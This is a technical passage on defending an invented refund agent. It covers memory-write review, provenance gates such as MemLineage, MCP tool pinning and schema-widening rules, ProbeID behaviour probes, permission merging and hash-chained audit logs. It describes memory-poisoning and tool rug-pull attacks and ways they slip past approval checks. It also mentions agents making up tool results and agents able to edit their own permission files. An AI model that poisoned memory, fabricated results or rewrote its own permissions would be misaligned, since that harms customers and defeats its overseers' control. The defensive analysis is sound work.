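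The auditor therefore also needs the settings and software version in use at the time. Springdrift gradually reduces a fact's confidence score, halving it every 30 days by default, and when two facts share a key, a cleanup job keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose the $500 rule started with a score of 0.9 and the $50 rule with 0.7. By March 9, the older rule is 34 days old and its score has fallen to

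0.9 × 2^(−34/30) ≈ 0.41

The job keeps the newer rule if it compares these reduced scores, but the older one if it compares the original scores. Two versions of a cleanup job could therefore produce different memories from identical files.

Other systems differ in when they settle such conflicts. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes APEX-MEM, which keeps everything and resolves changes when a question arrives, and TOKI, which moves overridden facts to audit records. APEX-MEM's approach preserves the most material, but the auditor has to rerun the resolving code for each question. For a shop's policies, it is simpler to settle each conflict once, when the new rule arrives, and record the decision.

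### Which writes pass, wait or go to a person

A history helps an auditor find a bad entry afterwards, but the shop would rather the agent never used the entry. *MemArbiter* (2026) describes a memory system that treats each new entry as a proposal with a stated source and scope. The software checks whether the proposal is valid and whether it duplicates or conflicts with an existing entry. It then rejects the proposal, merges it, inserts it or uses it to overwrite an outdated entry. A shop that wants human review can add the option of holding an entry until a person or another system confirms it.

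The review of a memory entry should depend first on what the entry could authorise. A note that one customer prefers store credit affects only that customer, but "Refunds up to $500 need no approval" could lead the agent to refund anybody. The harness can treat every entry as information only, unless its source is allowed to set policy. It should identify the source from the login or tool call that delivered the text, not from the text itself.

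When a new entry contradicts an existing one, the shop should let it replace the old entry only if its source has at least as much authority. Zep expires an existing fact when new information contradicts it. If the shop kept policies and customers' claims in one graph, a customer who wrote that the limit was back to $500 might cause Zep to expire the official $50 rule.

In the invented shop, these rules could produce the following decisions:

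| Proposed entry | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Order 48213 arrived damaged | Order system | Pass |
| This customer prefers store credit | The customer, logged in | Pass, for this customer only |
| This customer has a new bank account | The customer, by email | Hold until the payment system confirms the owner |
| An employee promised refunds up to $500 | A customer | Pass as a claim by that customer, with no authority |
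| Refunds up to $50 need no approval | Administrator | Send to the finance manager |
| Two refund rules merged into one | Consolidation job | Send to the finance manager |

A held entry stays out of retrieval until the check succeeds, and the harness discards it if nothing confirms it within, say, a week. The finance manager should see the proposed text, with its source, scope and start date, next to the entry it would replace. The merged rule needs approval even if the finance manager approved both originals, because the model that merged them may have changed their meaning.

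### How many writes a person would have to review

Suppose the shop's agents write 10,000 entries a day, of which 10 are bad, and an automatic detector decides which entries a person must review. The detector catches 90% of the bad entries and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. These rates are assumptions. The detector flags

0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 = 9 + 199.8 ≈ 209

entries a day. Only 9 of them, about 4%, are bad. At three minutes each, the reviews take about ten and a half hours, and a reviewer who approves 22 entries for every one rejected may well stop reading carefully.

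The 90% may also be too high. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tested caught only 42.5% of attacks that had no recognisable signs of manipulation. At that rate, the reviewer would still receive about 204 entries a day, but only 4 of them would be bad.

The shop can instead review only the entries that could authorise an action. Suppose there are 500 of these among the 10,000 daily entries. They would include most of the bad ones, say 8 of the 10, because an attacker who wants money has to plant something that permits a payment.

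| | All entries | Only entries that could authorise an action |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the detector examines | 10,000 | 500 |
| Bad entries among them | 10 | 8 |
| Bad entries flagged | 9 | 7.2 |
| Good entries flagged | 199.8 | 9.8 |
| Total for a person to review | about 209 | about 17 |
| Share of reviewed entries that are bad | 4% | 42% |
| Review time at three minutes each | 10.4 hours | 51 minutes |

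The share of bad entries among those the reviewer sees rises only if bad entries are concentrated in this group. If they were spread evenly, the 500 entries would contain one bad entry every two days on average. The reviewer would see about 10 entries a day, and still only 4% of them would be bad. The workload falls either way, because the detector examines far fewer good entries.

Narrowing the review leaves two gaps. The detector misses 0.8 of the 8 dangerous entries a day, or nearly 300 a year. The 9,500 unreviewed entries also contain 2 bad ones, which could release money unless the harness stops unreviewed entries from authorising payments. Labelling an entry "information only" does little to prevent this if the model can still read it and call `issue_refund`.

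### How MemLineage limits what an entry can authorise

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system that checks the origin of the memories behind an action before a tool runs. It works in six steps:

1. When the agent writes an entry, the software records who wrote it, fingerprints of its source and of the prompt at that moment, and a trust level. It also lists the entry's parents, meaning the earlier entries that were in the prompt.
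2. The software signs this record with the writer's cryptographic key, so nobody without the key can forge an entry or alter its trust level unnoticed.
3. It adds a fingerprint of the signed entry to an append-only log. If someone later deletes the entry, the log gains a deletion notice and keeps the original fingerprint.
4. It calculates the new entry's trust level from those of its parents.
5. When the harness retrieves an entry, the software verifies the signature and the log, then places the text in the prompt with its trust level attached.
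6. Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks which entries the call's arguments came from. It can allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the model try again. It can also replace an untrusted argument with a value from an approved source.

Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside material, so a higher number means less trust. Each parent *p* of a new entry *c* has a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the text. Parents count only if their weight exceeds a threshold τ, and the new entry takes the worst level among them:

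trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : weight(*p*, *c*) > τ }

Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes that refunds up to $500 need no approval, and the agent summarises this message together with the official policy. The message has level 3 and weight 0.8, while the policy has level 0 and weight 0.9. Both weights exceed τ, which is 0.3, so both sources count and the summary gets level 3. The summary's signature is valid because the agent wrote it, but the gate blocks a $400 refund that relies on it. If the message's weight were 0.2, which is below τ, the summary would get level 0 and the gate would allow the refund.

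The choice of weights is therefore critical. The simplest method gives every entry in the prompt a weight of 1. This never overlooks a recorded parent, but in a refund agent almost every prompt contains customer text, so almost every new memory would count as untrusted. The agent could still use these memories to answer questions. A second model can estimate the weights more selectively, at the risk of losing track of an attack over several rewrites. Ouyang and Hou simulate a judge whose weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% with each rewrite. The fifth weight is

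0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.216

With τ at 0.3, the fifth copy loses its untrusted label.

In a scripted test, three memory attacks all succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack by an unregistered writer, while MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixes the behaviour of both the attacker and the agent, so the test shows that MemLineage works as designed but not how often it would work in practice.

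The tests with real models are small. In one, an agent summarised an untrusted document into memory and later recalled the summary. GPT-5.3-Codex made the unwanted tool call in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the paper's confidence interval for the MemLineage result includes true rates as high as 16%. Ouyang and Hou also tested six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, using an agent set up to trust tool output. All six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none did with MemLineage.

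Blocking a payment doesn't complete the customer's task. In the banking test, the agent finished two of the six tasks when the gate only blocked calls, and four when the gate could replace bad arguments. The replacement values came from bills that the benchmark supplied as trusted, and a company would need its own reliable source. In the shop, this could be the order system's record of the original payment method.

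Checking individual arguments also avoids unnecessary refusals. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a gate that refused every sensitive call when the prompt contained untrusted text completed none of the legitimate actions. A gate that checked each argument completed nine and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

MemLineage's most serious weakness is that, by default, it trusts entries that have no recorded parents. If the harness fails to record that a summary came from a customer's message, the summary can authorise a payment. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on such entries, but it also blocks legitimate instructions that a user stored directly, unless the user confirms them again. The stricter setting is the better default for a payment tool. Like the labelling rule of Zhan and colleagues, MemLineage trusts whatever users write,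 so the shop would have to stop it from trusting what customers write.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Writing an entry took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72 milliseconds.

### A second check when the agent retrieves an entry

A reviewer can't foresee every question for which the harness will retrieve an entry. A customer's preference for store credit matters when the agent pays a refund, but it shouldn't influence whether the agent accepts that a parcel was damaged. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested a check that runs after retrieval and before the model answers.

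In one design, a model reads the question and all the retrieved entries, then labels each entry by features such as whether it is a fact or an opinion, whom it concerns and whether it is current. Fixed rules use these labels to determine what goes into the prompt. One version filters whole entries, while the other splits them into parts, so that a preference can be included even if a doubtful claim in the same sentence is left out.

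On 1,200 test questions, the rate of wrong behaviour was 46.2% when the harness inserted every retrieved entry unchanged. It fell to 39.5% with whole entries and 37.4% with split ones. The rate fell most on questions with an objective answer that a stored preference could distort, where splitting reduced it from 45.2% to 20.4%. A filter based on relevance made no difference on these questions, probably because the misleading entries were relevant to the topic.

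The check also blocked useful entries. Agents failed to apply an appropriate preference in 20.0% of cases with split entries, compared with 14.7% without the check. Liu and Ding had set two targets in advance, a 10-point overall improvement and little loss of personalisation, and their system missed both. A language model scored the answers to these questions, and no human verified those scores.

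When a stored claim contradicted evidence in the same prompt, the model followed the stored claim in 91.7% of cases without the check and in 84.0% with split entries. With memory switched off, it was never misled. The experiment tested only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its reasoning mode disabled, and a reasoning model might do better. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that showing the agent the current policy document will override an old refund rule retrieved from memory.

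### Erasing personal data from a permanent history

A store that never deletes anything conflicts with privacy law when its entries concern people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in many circumstances. Exceptions cover data the company must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so the invented shop might have to keep a payment record while deleting the messages that led to it.

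Append-only designs make such a deletion difficult. If the shop used Springdrift and removed a customer's line from a memory file, the line would remain in earlier git commits and in any remote copy of the repository. In Zep, a developer deletes a fact by deleting its edge, the link in the graph that stores it. The shop would also have to delete the message from which Zep extracted the fact, and any other facts drawn from that message. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in a summary or another derived copy. They list five properties that an agent's state should preserve, and one is that deletions extend to derived material.

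One solution is to keep personal text out of the permanent history. MemLineage's log, for example, contains only a fingerprint calculated from each entry's identifier and signature. If the shop deleted an entry's text from the memory store, the log would still prove that the entry had existed and when someone removed it. The signature also covers a random number stored with the entry, so once the shop deletes that number too, nobody can recover the text by guessing likely wordings and comparing fingerprints.

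Another solution is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. This makes the text unreadable everywhere, including in old backups, but only if no copy of the key survives. Springdrift saves its whole directory to git every few minutes, so a key file in that directory would end up in the git history with the text it protects. The shop would have to store the keys elsewhere and keep them out of its long-term backups.

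Data-protection authorities have considered both methods for blockchains, which also retain every entry. In 2018 guidance, the French authority, CNIL, said that destroying a key, or deleting the outside data that a stored hash refers to, can make data practically inaccessible. It said this comes close to the effect of erasure, but did not treat the two as strictly equivalent. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains that treat encrypted and hashed personal data as still personal. A company that destroys keys can therefore reasonably argue that it has in effect erased the text, but deleting the text itself is safer wherever the system allows it.

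Reviewing new entries can make later erasure much easier. If the shop keeps each customer's details in entries limited to that customer, it can delete them or destroy one key without touching its policies. A consolidation job undermines this when it merges a customer's details into a general rule, such as "Refund parcels left in the rain, as with Ms Keller's order in March." The finance manager who reviews that entry should remove the name and order before approving it, because the rule will stay in the permanent history after the shop has deleted everything else about Ms Keller.

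## Detecting and reviewing changes to tools and permissions

The invented shop can hold a new memory entry for review because the entry passes through the shop's own software before being saved. It can't hold a tool change this way, because the supplier makes the change on the supplier's server. To detect the change, the harness has to keep a fingerprint of the approved definition and compare later versions with it, which engineers call pinning.

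### From a list of sources to a recorded decision

For the refund agent, the work would go in this order:

1. List every place from which the agent gets tools or permissions. These include the harness's built-in tools, each MCP server, the settings files for the project and the user, and the access token the agent presents to each server. A server may offer different tools to different callers, so the shop has to fetch the lists with the agent's own token.
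2. Put each definition into a standard form. For JSON, this means sorting the keys and removing the spaces between them, as the technical document RFC 8785 describes. The wording of the descriptions stays exactly as it is, because the model reads all of it.
3. Hash the result, and store the hash with the full text and the server's identity.
4. Compare hashes every time the harness loads a definition. The comparison is with the last approved version, which may be older than the last version loaded.
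5. If the hashes differ, classify the difference as a change of wording, a change to the arguments, or a new or missing tool. For permissions, work out which calls the new rules allow or block.
6. Show the old and new text to someone with authority over what the tool does. For `issue_refund`, that is the finance manager.
7. Record the decision, even if it is a refusal, and tie the approval to the hash. An approval tied to the tool's name would survive any later change, as it did in Cursor.

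While a change awaits review, the harness can keep giving the model the tool's approved definition and reject any call that doesn't match it. This works only if the server still accepts calls that follow that definition. Otherwise the harness has to remove the tool and tell the model it is gone, because agents sometimes make up results for tools they no longer have.

### What the approver has to see

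The approver needs to read exactly the text that the model will receive, but an approval window can easily show something different. The safest source for the window is the finished text that the harness is about to put into the prompt. Tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have an optional `title` for display. A window that shows only the title and the first line of the description would hide the rest of the description and any text nested in the input schema. Some characters are invisible on a screen but still reach the model, so the window should print their codes. When two servers offer tools with the same name, MCP recommends that the client tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix. The model then receives a name that neither server published.

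Here is how the window might show a change to the invented payment tool:

```diff
  "name": "issue_refund",
- "description": "Pay a refund to the customer's original payment method. Look up the order first.",
+ "description": "Pay a refund to the original payment method or another account.",
  ...
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in US dollars" },
+     "destination": {
+       "type": "string",
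+       "description": "Account to credit. Defaults to the original payment method."
+     }
```

The supplier's release notes might mention refunds to other accounts but not the deletion of the instruction to look up the order. A summary written by a model could miss the deletion too, and an attacker could word a description to mislead the model that summarises it. Summaries can help an approver find the important lines, but the approver still has to read the full text before approving the change.

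### When a schema widens

A schema widens when its new version accepts argument values that the old one refused. Let [S] and [S′] be the sets of calls that the old and new schemas accept, respectively. The schema has widened if [S′] contains a call that is not in [S].

Software developers usually check instead for backward compatibility, which means that every old call still works ([S] ⊆ [S′]). A compatible update can still widen what an agent can do. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument that selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a company that had restricted `command` with one interpreter in mind could no longer be sure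 what would run.

A check that applies the definition of widening strictly would miss a risky change to the refund agent's payment tool, `issue_refund`. JSON Schema accepts undeclared fields unless the schema forbids them, and this tool's schema doesn't. It therefore already accepts a call containing `destination`, with any type of value. When the supplier declares `destination` as a string, the schema accepts fewer calls than before, even though the model's input now includes an option to send refunds to other accounts.

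The harness can avoid this by adding `"additionalProperties": false` to every object in the schemas it loads and rejecting calls with undeclared fields. If both versions include that line, the new `destination` field counts as widening.

A malicious supplier could also split the change into two releases. The first removes the ban on undeclared fields, and the second declares the field the supplier wants, so the addition looks like a restriction. When Ameur and colleagues staged this attack, it succeeded under a rule that checked only compatibility and failed under pinning. Removing the ban is also common in ordinary releases and accounted for 129 of the 580 compatible schema changes they found.

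### How many re-approvals each rule requires

Ameur and colleagues compared approval rules using 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Some were official reference servers, and the rest were among the most downloaded servers from other suppliers. The researchers compared successive releases and counted how often each rule would have sent an already approved tool back to a person for approval.

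The table gives their counts and then each rule's effect on four possible changes to the invented payment tool. In these examples, the schemas forbid undeclared fields. In the last column, the supplier changes the declared default of `destination`, an already approved argument, from the original payment method to store credit.

| A person reviews the tool again if… | Re-approvals | "Look up the order first" deleted | Maximum of $500 added to `amount` | `destination` added | Default `destination` changed |
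|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything in the definition changed | 2,004 | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| the input schema changed | 1,197 | Pass | Review | Review | Review |
| the schema accepts a call it used to refuse | 693 | Pass | Pass | Review | Pass |
| SchemaCaps finds possible new authority | 645 | Pass | Pass | Review | Review |
| an old call no longer works | 617 | Pass | Review | Pass | Pass |

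The last column shows how the simple widening rule can fail. Both schemas accept the same calls, but a call that omits `destination` now pays store credit. SchemaCaps compares the values that take effect, including declared defaults, and requires a review whenever it can't determine whether a change adds authority. The simple rule let through 22 changes that SchemaCaps would have stopped, including 7 that it classified as adding authority and 15 that it couldn't classify. SchemaCaps still needed fewer reviews overall, apparently because checking arguments one by one gives an answer in some cases where comparing whole schemas doesn't.

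The compatibility rule requires the fewest reviews, but mostly of the wrong changes. Of the 580 compatible changes, 412 widened at least one argument, and the rule would have accepted all 412. Many were probably harmless, such as a new way to page through results, but by the researchers' own labelling, at least 76 added or widened an argument that can redirect an action, send data somewhere or change how a command runs. SchemaCaps can skip arguments that a company has marked as harmless. Sorting arguments automatically by name would have cut the reviews to 413, but it missed at least 40% of the important arguments in a hand-labelled sample.

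Tools that a release adds are extra. There were 907 of them, and every rule treats a new tool as needing approval.

The sample isn't random, so the totals don't predict what another company would face. Most re-approvals were for servers from suppliers outside the official project. Each new release of these servers required 8.3 re-approvals on average under full pinning and 2.7 under SchemaCaps, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for the official servers. Ameur and colleagues also found and corrected a mistake in their rule, which had accepted 27 of 330 authority-adding changes in an artificial benchmark. The corrected rule accepted none, but it may require more reviews in future because the July revision of MCP allows conditions and alternatives in tool schemas, which often prevent SchemaCaps from reaching a decision.

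SchemaCaps ignores tool descriptions. In 807 of the 2,004 cases, only the description changed, or only the description and title. Ignoring descriptions is a serious omission for an agent that pays refunds, because a change can delete an instruction, as happened with the one to look up the order. The shop should pin the whole definition of `issue_refund`, even though this means more reviews.

### How client programs react to a changed tool

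Few companies can rely on their existing software to do any of this. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products at the end of September 2026. They built a server whose `read_file` tool changed mid-session. The new schema removed a restriction that kept the tool inside a sandbox and added a `webhookUrl` argument, but the tool's name and description stayed the same. The server sent a notification of the change, and the client fetched the new tool list and called the tool with a value that only the new schema accepts.

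| Product | Evidence | Response to the wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP toolkits for TypeScript and Python | Test | Sent the call without comparing definitions |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test | Sent the call by default; an optional check reports a change |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
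| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Unknown |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Test | No warning, because it hashed only the description |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined required a new approval. The lack of a new approval step is less surprising in the toolkits than in a finished application, because toolkits are meant for developers, who can add a comparison themselves. The results for Claude Code come only from documentation, so the program may behave differently. The scanner's developers removed its pinning feature in version 0.4.6.

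A company can also put the check in a separate program between the client and the server. Ameur and colleagues built a prototype that hides a changed tool from the model and refuses calls to it until someone approves the new version. It added about half a millisecond to each call. Judging a changed definition took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 10.5 seconds, but the program does this only once per change. The prototype handles only one server at a time, and the server must be on the same machine.

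### What the MCP specification requires

The July 2026 rules for tools don't require a client to ask for consent again when a tool's definition changes, and the Model Context Protocol's list of changes since November 2025 doesn't add such a requirement. The rules recommend that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them. Someone who reads the `destination` of every refund could stop a bad payment even after missing the change to the tool, but the shop uses an agent so that nobody has to do this.

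The previous version, the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), comes closer to a requirement. It states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but "must" is in lower case there, and the document treats such words as binding only when they are in capitals. It also states that the protocol can't enforce these principles itself. Consenting to a tool call is also different from consenting to a new definition of the tool, and a user who has told the client to stop asking about that tool does neither.

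Some of the July rules make pinning easier. A server must not vary its tool list from one connection to another, and it should return unchanged tools in the same order. An auditor who uses the agent's credentials can therefore expect the same list as the agent, except when caching delays an update.

Those delays can exceed the server's suggested caching period, because the Model Context Protocol lets a client keep using an expired list if it can't fetch a new one. Long lists arrive in pages, each with its own expiry time, so a client may combine old definitions from one page with new ones from another. Change notices don't fully solve this. The July revision ended the redelivery of messages lost when a connection breaks, so a client that is briefly offline may never get the notice. The shop should therefore check early when a notice arrives, but still compare definitions at every load. For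 a periodic audit, it should fetch all the pages again from the beginning.

### Different behaviour under the same definition

Ameur and colleagues staged a change to the program behind an unchanged definition, and the change got past every rule they tested, including full pinning. Pinning the version of the server's software helps only partly. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test calls to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different answers over that time, even though the researchers had pinned each server's version.

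Three of the seven were weather tools with legitimately updated content. Another three changed after reinstallation because a new version of a library they depended on worded its error messages differently. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and after 55 days its answers had nothing in common with the original ones by the study's measure. The researchers found no sign of malice in any of these changes.

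ProbeID uses such test calls to check whether a tool has changed. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid calls and stores the tool's answers. Later it repeats a secret random selection of those calls. It removes details that are expected to vary, such as timestamps, before comparing the new answers with the stored ones. If they differ too much, ProbeID blocks the agent from using the tool.

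In an experiment with 16 benchmark tasks, Chen and colleagues replaced tools on four servers with versions that had the same descriptions but returned altered results.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 (6.3%) | 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) |
| Tasks with at least one wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

By the benchmark's measure, the refusals caused no task failures, since the agent succeeded at all 16 tasks with and without the check. But it also succeeded when it received wrong values in 15 of the 16, so the measure is too insensitive to show whether the refusals did any harm. A refund agent that couldn't look up orders would certainly leave customers waiting.

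All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test calls missed the change. One depended on data created by earlier calls, which the tests had never made. The other had only seven distinct test calls. More repetitions wouldn't help with either. Even where the tests can reach a change, they may miss it if it affects few inputs. If a tool now answers a fraction φ of inputs differently, the chance that *m* random test calls include at least one of them is

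1 − (1 − φ)^*m*

If a change affects 5% of inputs, 32 calls give an 81% chance of detecting it and 64 calls give a 96% chance. These figures assume that a single different answer raises the alarm. ProbeID's main method instead averages the differences and tolerates small ones, because some tools' answers naturally vary. In a separate test on 22 local tools, this method missed a change to 5% of inputs on 14 of them, even when it used every stored call.

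The invented shop could use this method on `lookup_order`. It would keep a few dozen closed orders with known details and look some of them up every day. If the supplier reversed the scale for damaged parcels, the first check after the change would show it. The shop should replace the test orders from time to time, since a dishonest supplier that recognised them could answer those correctly and falsify the rest. The shop can't test `issue_refund` this way without paying out money, unless the supplier offers a test system, which might run different code from the live one.

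Comparing answers would not have exposed postmark-mcp's secret copying of emails, as long as its replies stayed the same. Restricting which addresses a tool's program can contact is a better defence against that kind of change.

### Working out what the agent may do

Permissions need the same comparison as tools. The comparison should cover the effective permissions, meaning the set of calls that the harness would allow after combining all the settings files, because hashing each file separately isn't enough.

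Suppose the shop has a company-wide file that allows `issue_refund` for amounts up to $500. A developer's test file allows it up to $5,000. Whether the agent can now pay a $3,000 refund depends on how the harness combines the files:

| How the harness combines the files | Effective limit |
|---|---|
| The later file replaces the earlier one | $5,000 |
| A call needs permission from any one file | $5,000 |
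| A call needs permission from every file | $500 |
| The company file forbids amounts over $500, and any prohibition wins | $500 |

The second row is easy to overlook, because the company file is intact and still contains the number 500. In a harness that gathers the rules from all files and applies prohibitions first, the calls allowed without asking are

allowed = (A₁ ∪ A₂) − (D₁ ∪ D₂) − (Q₁ ∪ Q₂)

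where A₁ and A₂ are the calls that the two files allow, D₁ and D₂ those they forbid, and Q₁ and Q₂ those for which they require confirmation. Adding a file can only enlarge the first group, so an allowance of $500 never works as a ceiling. The company has to write the ceiling as a prohibition.

Permission rules that match tool names by pattern can also widen access without any edit to a file. If a rule allows every tool whose name begins with `issue_`, and the supplier adds `issue_store_credit`, the agent may use the new tool immediately. The harness should therefore replace each pattern with a list of the tools that currently match it, then hash the result.

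The access token also limits what the agent can do, because the server can refuse calls that the harness allows. But tokens tend to accumulate rights. When an operation needs an additional right, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* tells clients to request it together with all the rights they have requested before. It also lists silently changing what a right means as a common mistake. For example, a right that once allowed refunds might later allow changes to customers' accounts while keeping the same name.

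Running a few sample calls through the permission check can catch errors that comparing files would miss. The shop does this after each change and each time the harness starts, without executing the calls. The check should allow a $40 refund and reject a $3,000 refund or any refund with a `destination`. If the $3,000 refund passes, the harness shouldn't start the agent, whichever file or software update caused the error.

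The agent must not be able to write to any of the files that go into this calculation. If it can, it effectively has every permission those files could grant, because it can change a rule and then make the forbidden call. Denying it a file-editing tool is not enough if it can still run shell commands or update a shared project that contains a settings file. The shop should run the agent under an operating-system account that can read the settings but not change them. The approved hashes need the same protection, or the agent could change a definition and its hash together.

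This still allows an agent to propose a new rule. It also allows an "always allow" button, provided that the harness writes the rule only after a person clicks the button, and names that person in the audit record.

### Approval fatigue and automatic acceptance

Reviewers can tire of harmless tool changes just as they can of harmless memory entries. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that people may approve without reading even with the 645 re-approvals under their own rule, and they didn't test how real approvers behave. At three minutes each, the 2,004 reviews under full pinning would take 100 hours over 21 months, and the 645 would take 32. A company that uses all 39 servers can spare that time, so boredom is probably a greater danger than the hours required.

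There is a reasonable case for accepting most changes automatically, since routine maintenance causes most of them. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* attributes the false alarms to developers' own updates, and recommends sending changes that come with a new version number to an approval queue instead of the security team. Updates also repair security flaws, and a company that leaves them in a queue stays exposed. If the supplier runs the server, refusing the new definition doesn't bring back the old program, so the agent would be using new software with old instructions, which can cause errors.

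These arguments are strongest for changes that restrict a tool, such as a new maximum amount. The harness can accept those immediately and notify the person responsible. The arguments are weaker for changes to descriptions, even those of tools that only read data. The model reads all its tool descriptions together, so it could follow an instruction to approve every refund that was added to the description of `lookup_order`. Which changes to accept automatically should therefore depend on both the tool that changed and the most dangerous thing the agent can do. An agent that only searches public documentation could accept new wording without review. The refund agent can't safely do so, but it has only two tools, so reviewing every change to them would take little time.

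Companies with many tools can group re-approvals to reduce the number of decisions. The 2,004 re-approvals came from 565 comparisons between releases, so an approver who reviewed each release as a whole would have had at most 565 sessions. One server for automating mobile phones added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. An approver could decide once whether the agent should have access to those files and apply the decision to all 37 tools, as long as the harness confirmed that nothing else in their definitions had changed.

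## Protecting the audit trail and testing whether it is complete

The invented shop's audit trail should record every edit, approval and refund. To rely on the trail, an investigator needs to know that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed, that the entries are true, and that none are missing. A trail can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Property | How the refund agent's trail could lack it | What could reveal the problem |
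|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter an entry unnoticed | An administrator changes "$3,000" to "$300" in the record of a refund | Hashes, checked against a copy kept elsewhere |
| Entries are true | A developer cites an approval for a change that it didn't cover | The finance manager's own list of approvals |
| No entry is missing | An administrator edits the memory database directly, and no program writes a record | A comparison with the database or with another company's records |

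Cryptography helps mainly with detecting changes to records after they are written. If the harness records a false approval, a hash can show only that the record hasn't changed since, and hashing can't reveal events that the harness never recorded.

### A hash chain over three records

In a hash chain, the hash of each record covers both the record and the previous hash. If Xᵢ is the text of record *i*, its hash is

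Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, such as zero.

Suppose a developer at the shop raises the payment limit, the agent pays a $3,000 refund, and the developer restores the limit. Someone later changes the refund amount in the second record to $300. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

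| Record | Text | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment limit raised from $500 to $5,000 | 9a41… | 9a41… |
| 2 | Refund of $3,000 paid (now reads $300) | c7d2… | 15be… |
| 3 | Payment limit restored to $500 | 40ef… | e803… |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at record 2. Replacing that record's stored hash with 15be… only moves the mismatch to record 3, because the harness calculated 40ef… from c7d2…. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 also breaks the chain.

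### Depositing the latest hash elsewhere

Someone who can write to the whole file can replace the hash of record 2 and every hash after it. The calculation needs no secret key, and an ordinary computer could redo it in minutes, even for the 23 GB of records the shop's agents produce in a year. The result is a valid chain that contains a false refund. Signing the records doesn't prevent this if the same person can use the signing key.

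The shop could limit this risk by sending its latest hash every night to someone outside the company, such as its accountant. If the accountant received 40ef… before the alteration, the rewritten chain won't match it. That 32-byte value covers every record up to that point and proves that the records existed by the date the accountant received it. The accountant would still need a backup to learn that the original refund was for $3,000.

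Records added since the last deposit can still be altered without detection. If deposits are made at midnight, an administrator who wants to hide a refund paid at 10 a.m. has 14 hours to rewrite the chain. Hourly deposits reduce this to an hour at most.

An auditor also has to check the log's hash chain against the hashes the operator has already handed over. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for an untrusted operator and stresses that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. The paper also considers an operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each auditor. Both versions are valid chains, so neither auditor can detect the deception alone. The auditors have to compare the hashes they received, or the operator has to publish each hash where everyone sees the same value.

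### Proving that one record is among a million

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single record because the auditor needs every record between that one and the deposited hash. To verify one refund from June, the accountant might have to receive months of records about other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one hash remains at the top. With four records, it looks like this:

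```text
              root
            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
      h1     h2  h3     h4
```

Suppose the accountant holds the root and wants to check record 3. The shop sends the record with two hashes, h4 and h12. The accountant hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this matches the deposited root, the accountant knows the record was in the log without having seen the other three records.

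Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A million records is about 2²⁰, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A log whose length isn't a power of two may need up to twice as many hashes, according to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), which explains the method in detail.

Crosby and Wallach's prototype could prove that a randomly chosen event was among 80 million using about 3 kB of data, where a hash chain would have needed about 800 MB. It added 1,750 events a second on one processor core of the time. By comparison, the invented shop's 120,000 records a day average 1.4 a second.

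A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's records unchanged and in the same order. The accountant can therefore check the nightly deposits against each other without receiving the log.

Crosby and Wallach also extend the tree so that an auditor can search it without trusting the operator. In the shop's log, each point in the tree could store the largest refund below it, and the hashes would cover these amounts. An auditor who wants every refund above $50 can then skip any branch whose largest refund is $50 or less. If the shop omits one of these refunds from the results, the proof fails. The search still can't detect refunds that the harness failed to record or amounts that it recorded incorrectly.

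### The Agent Flight Recorder

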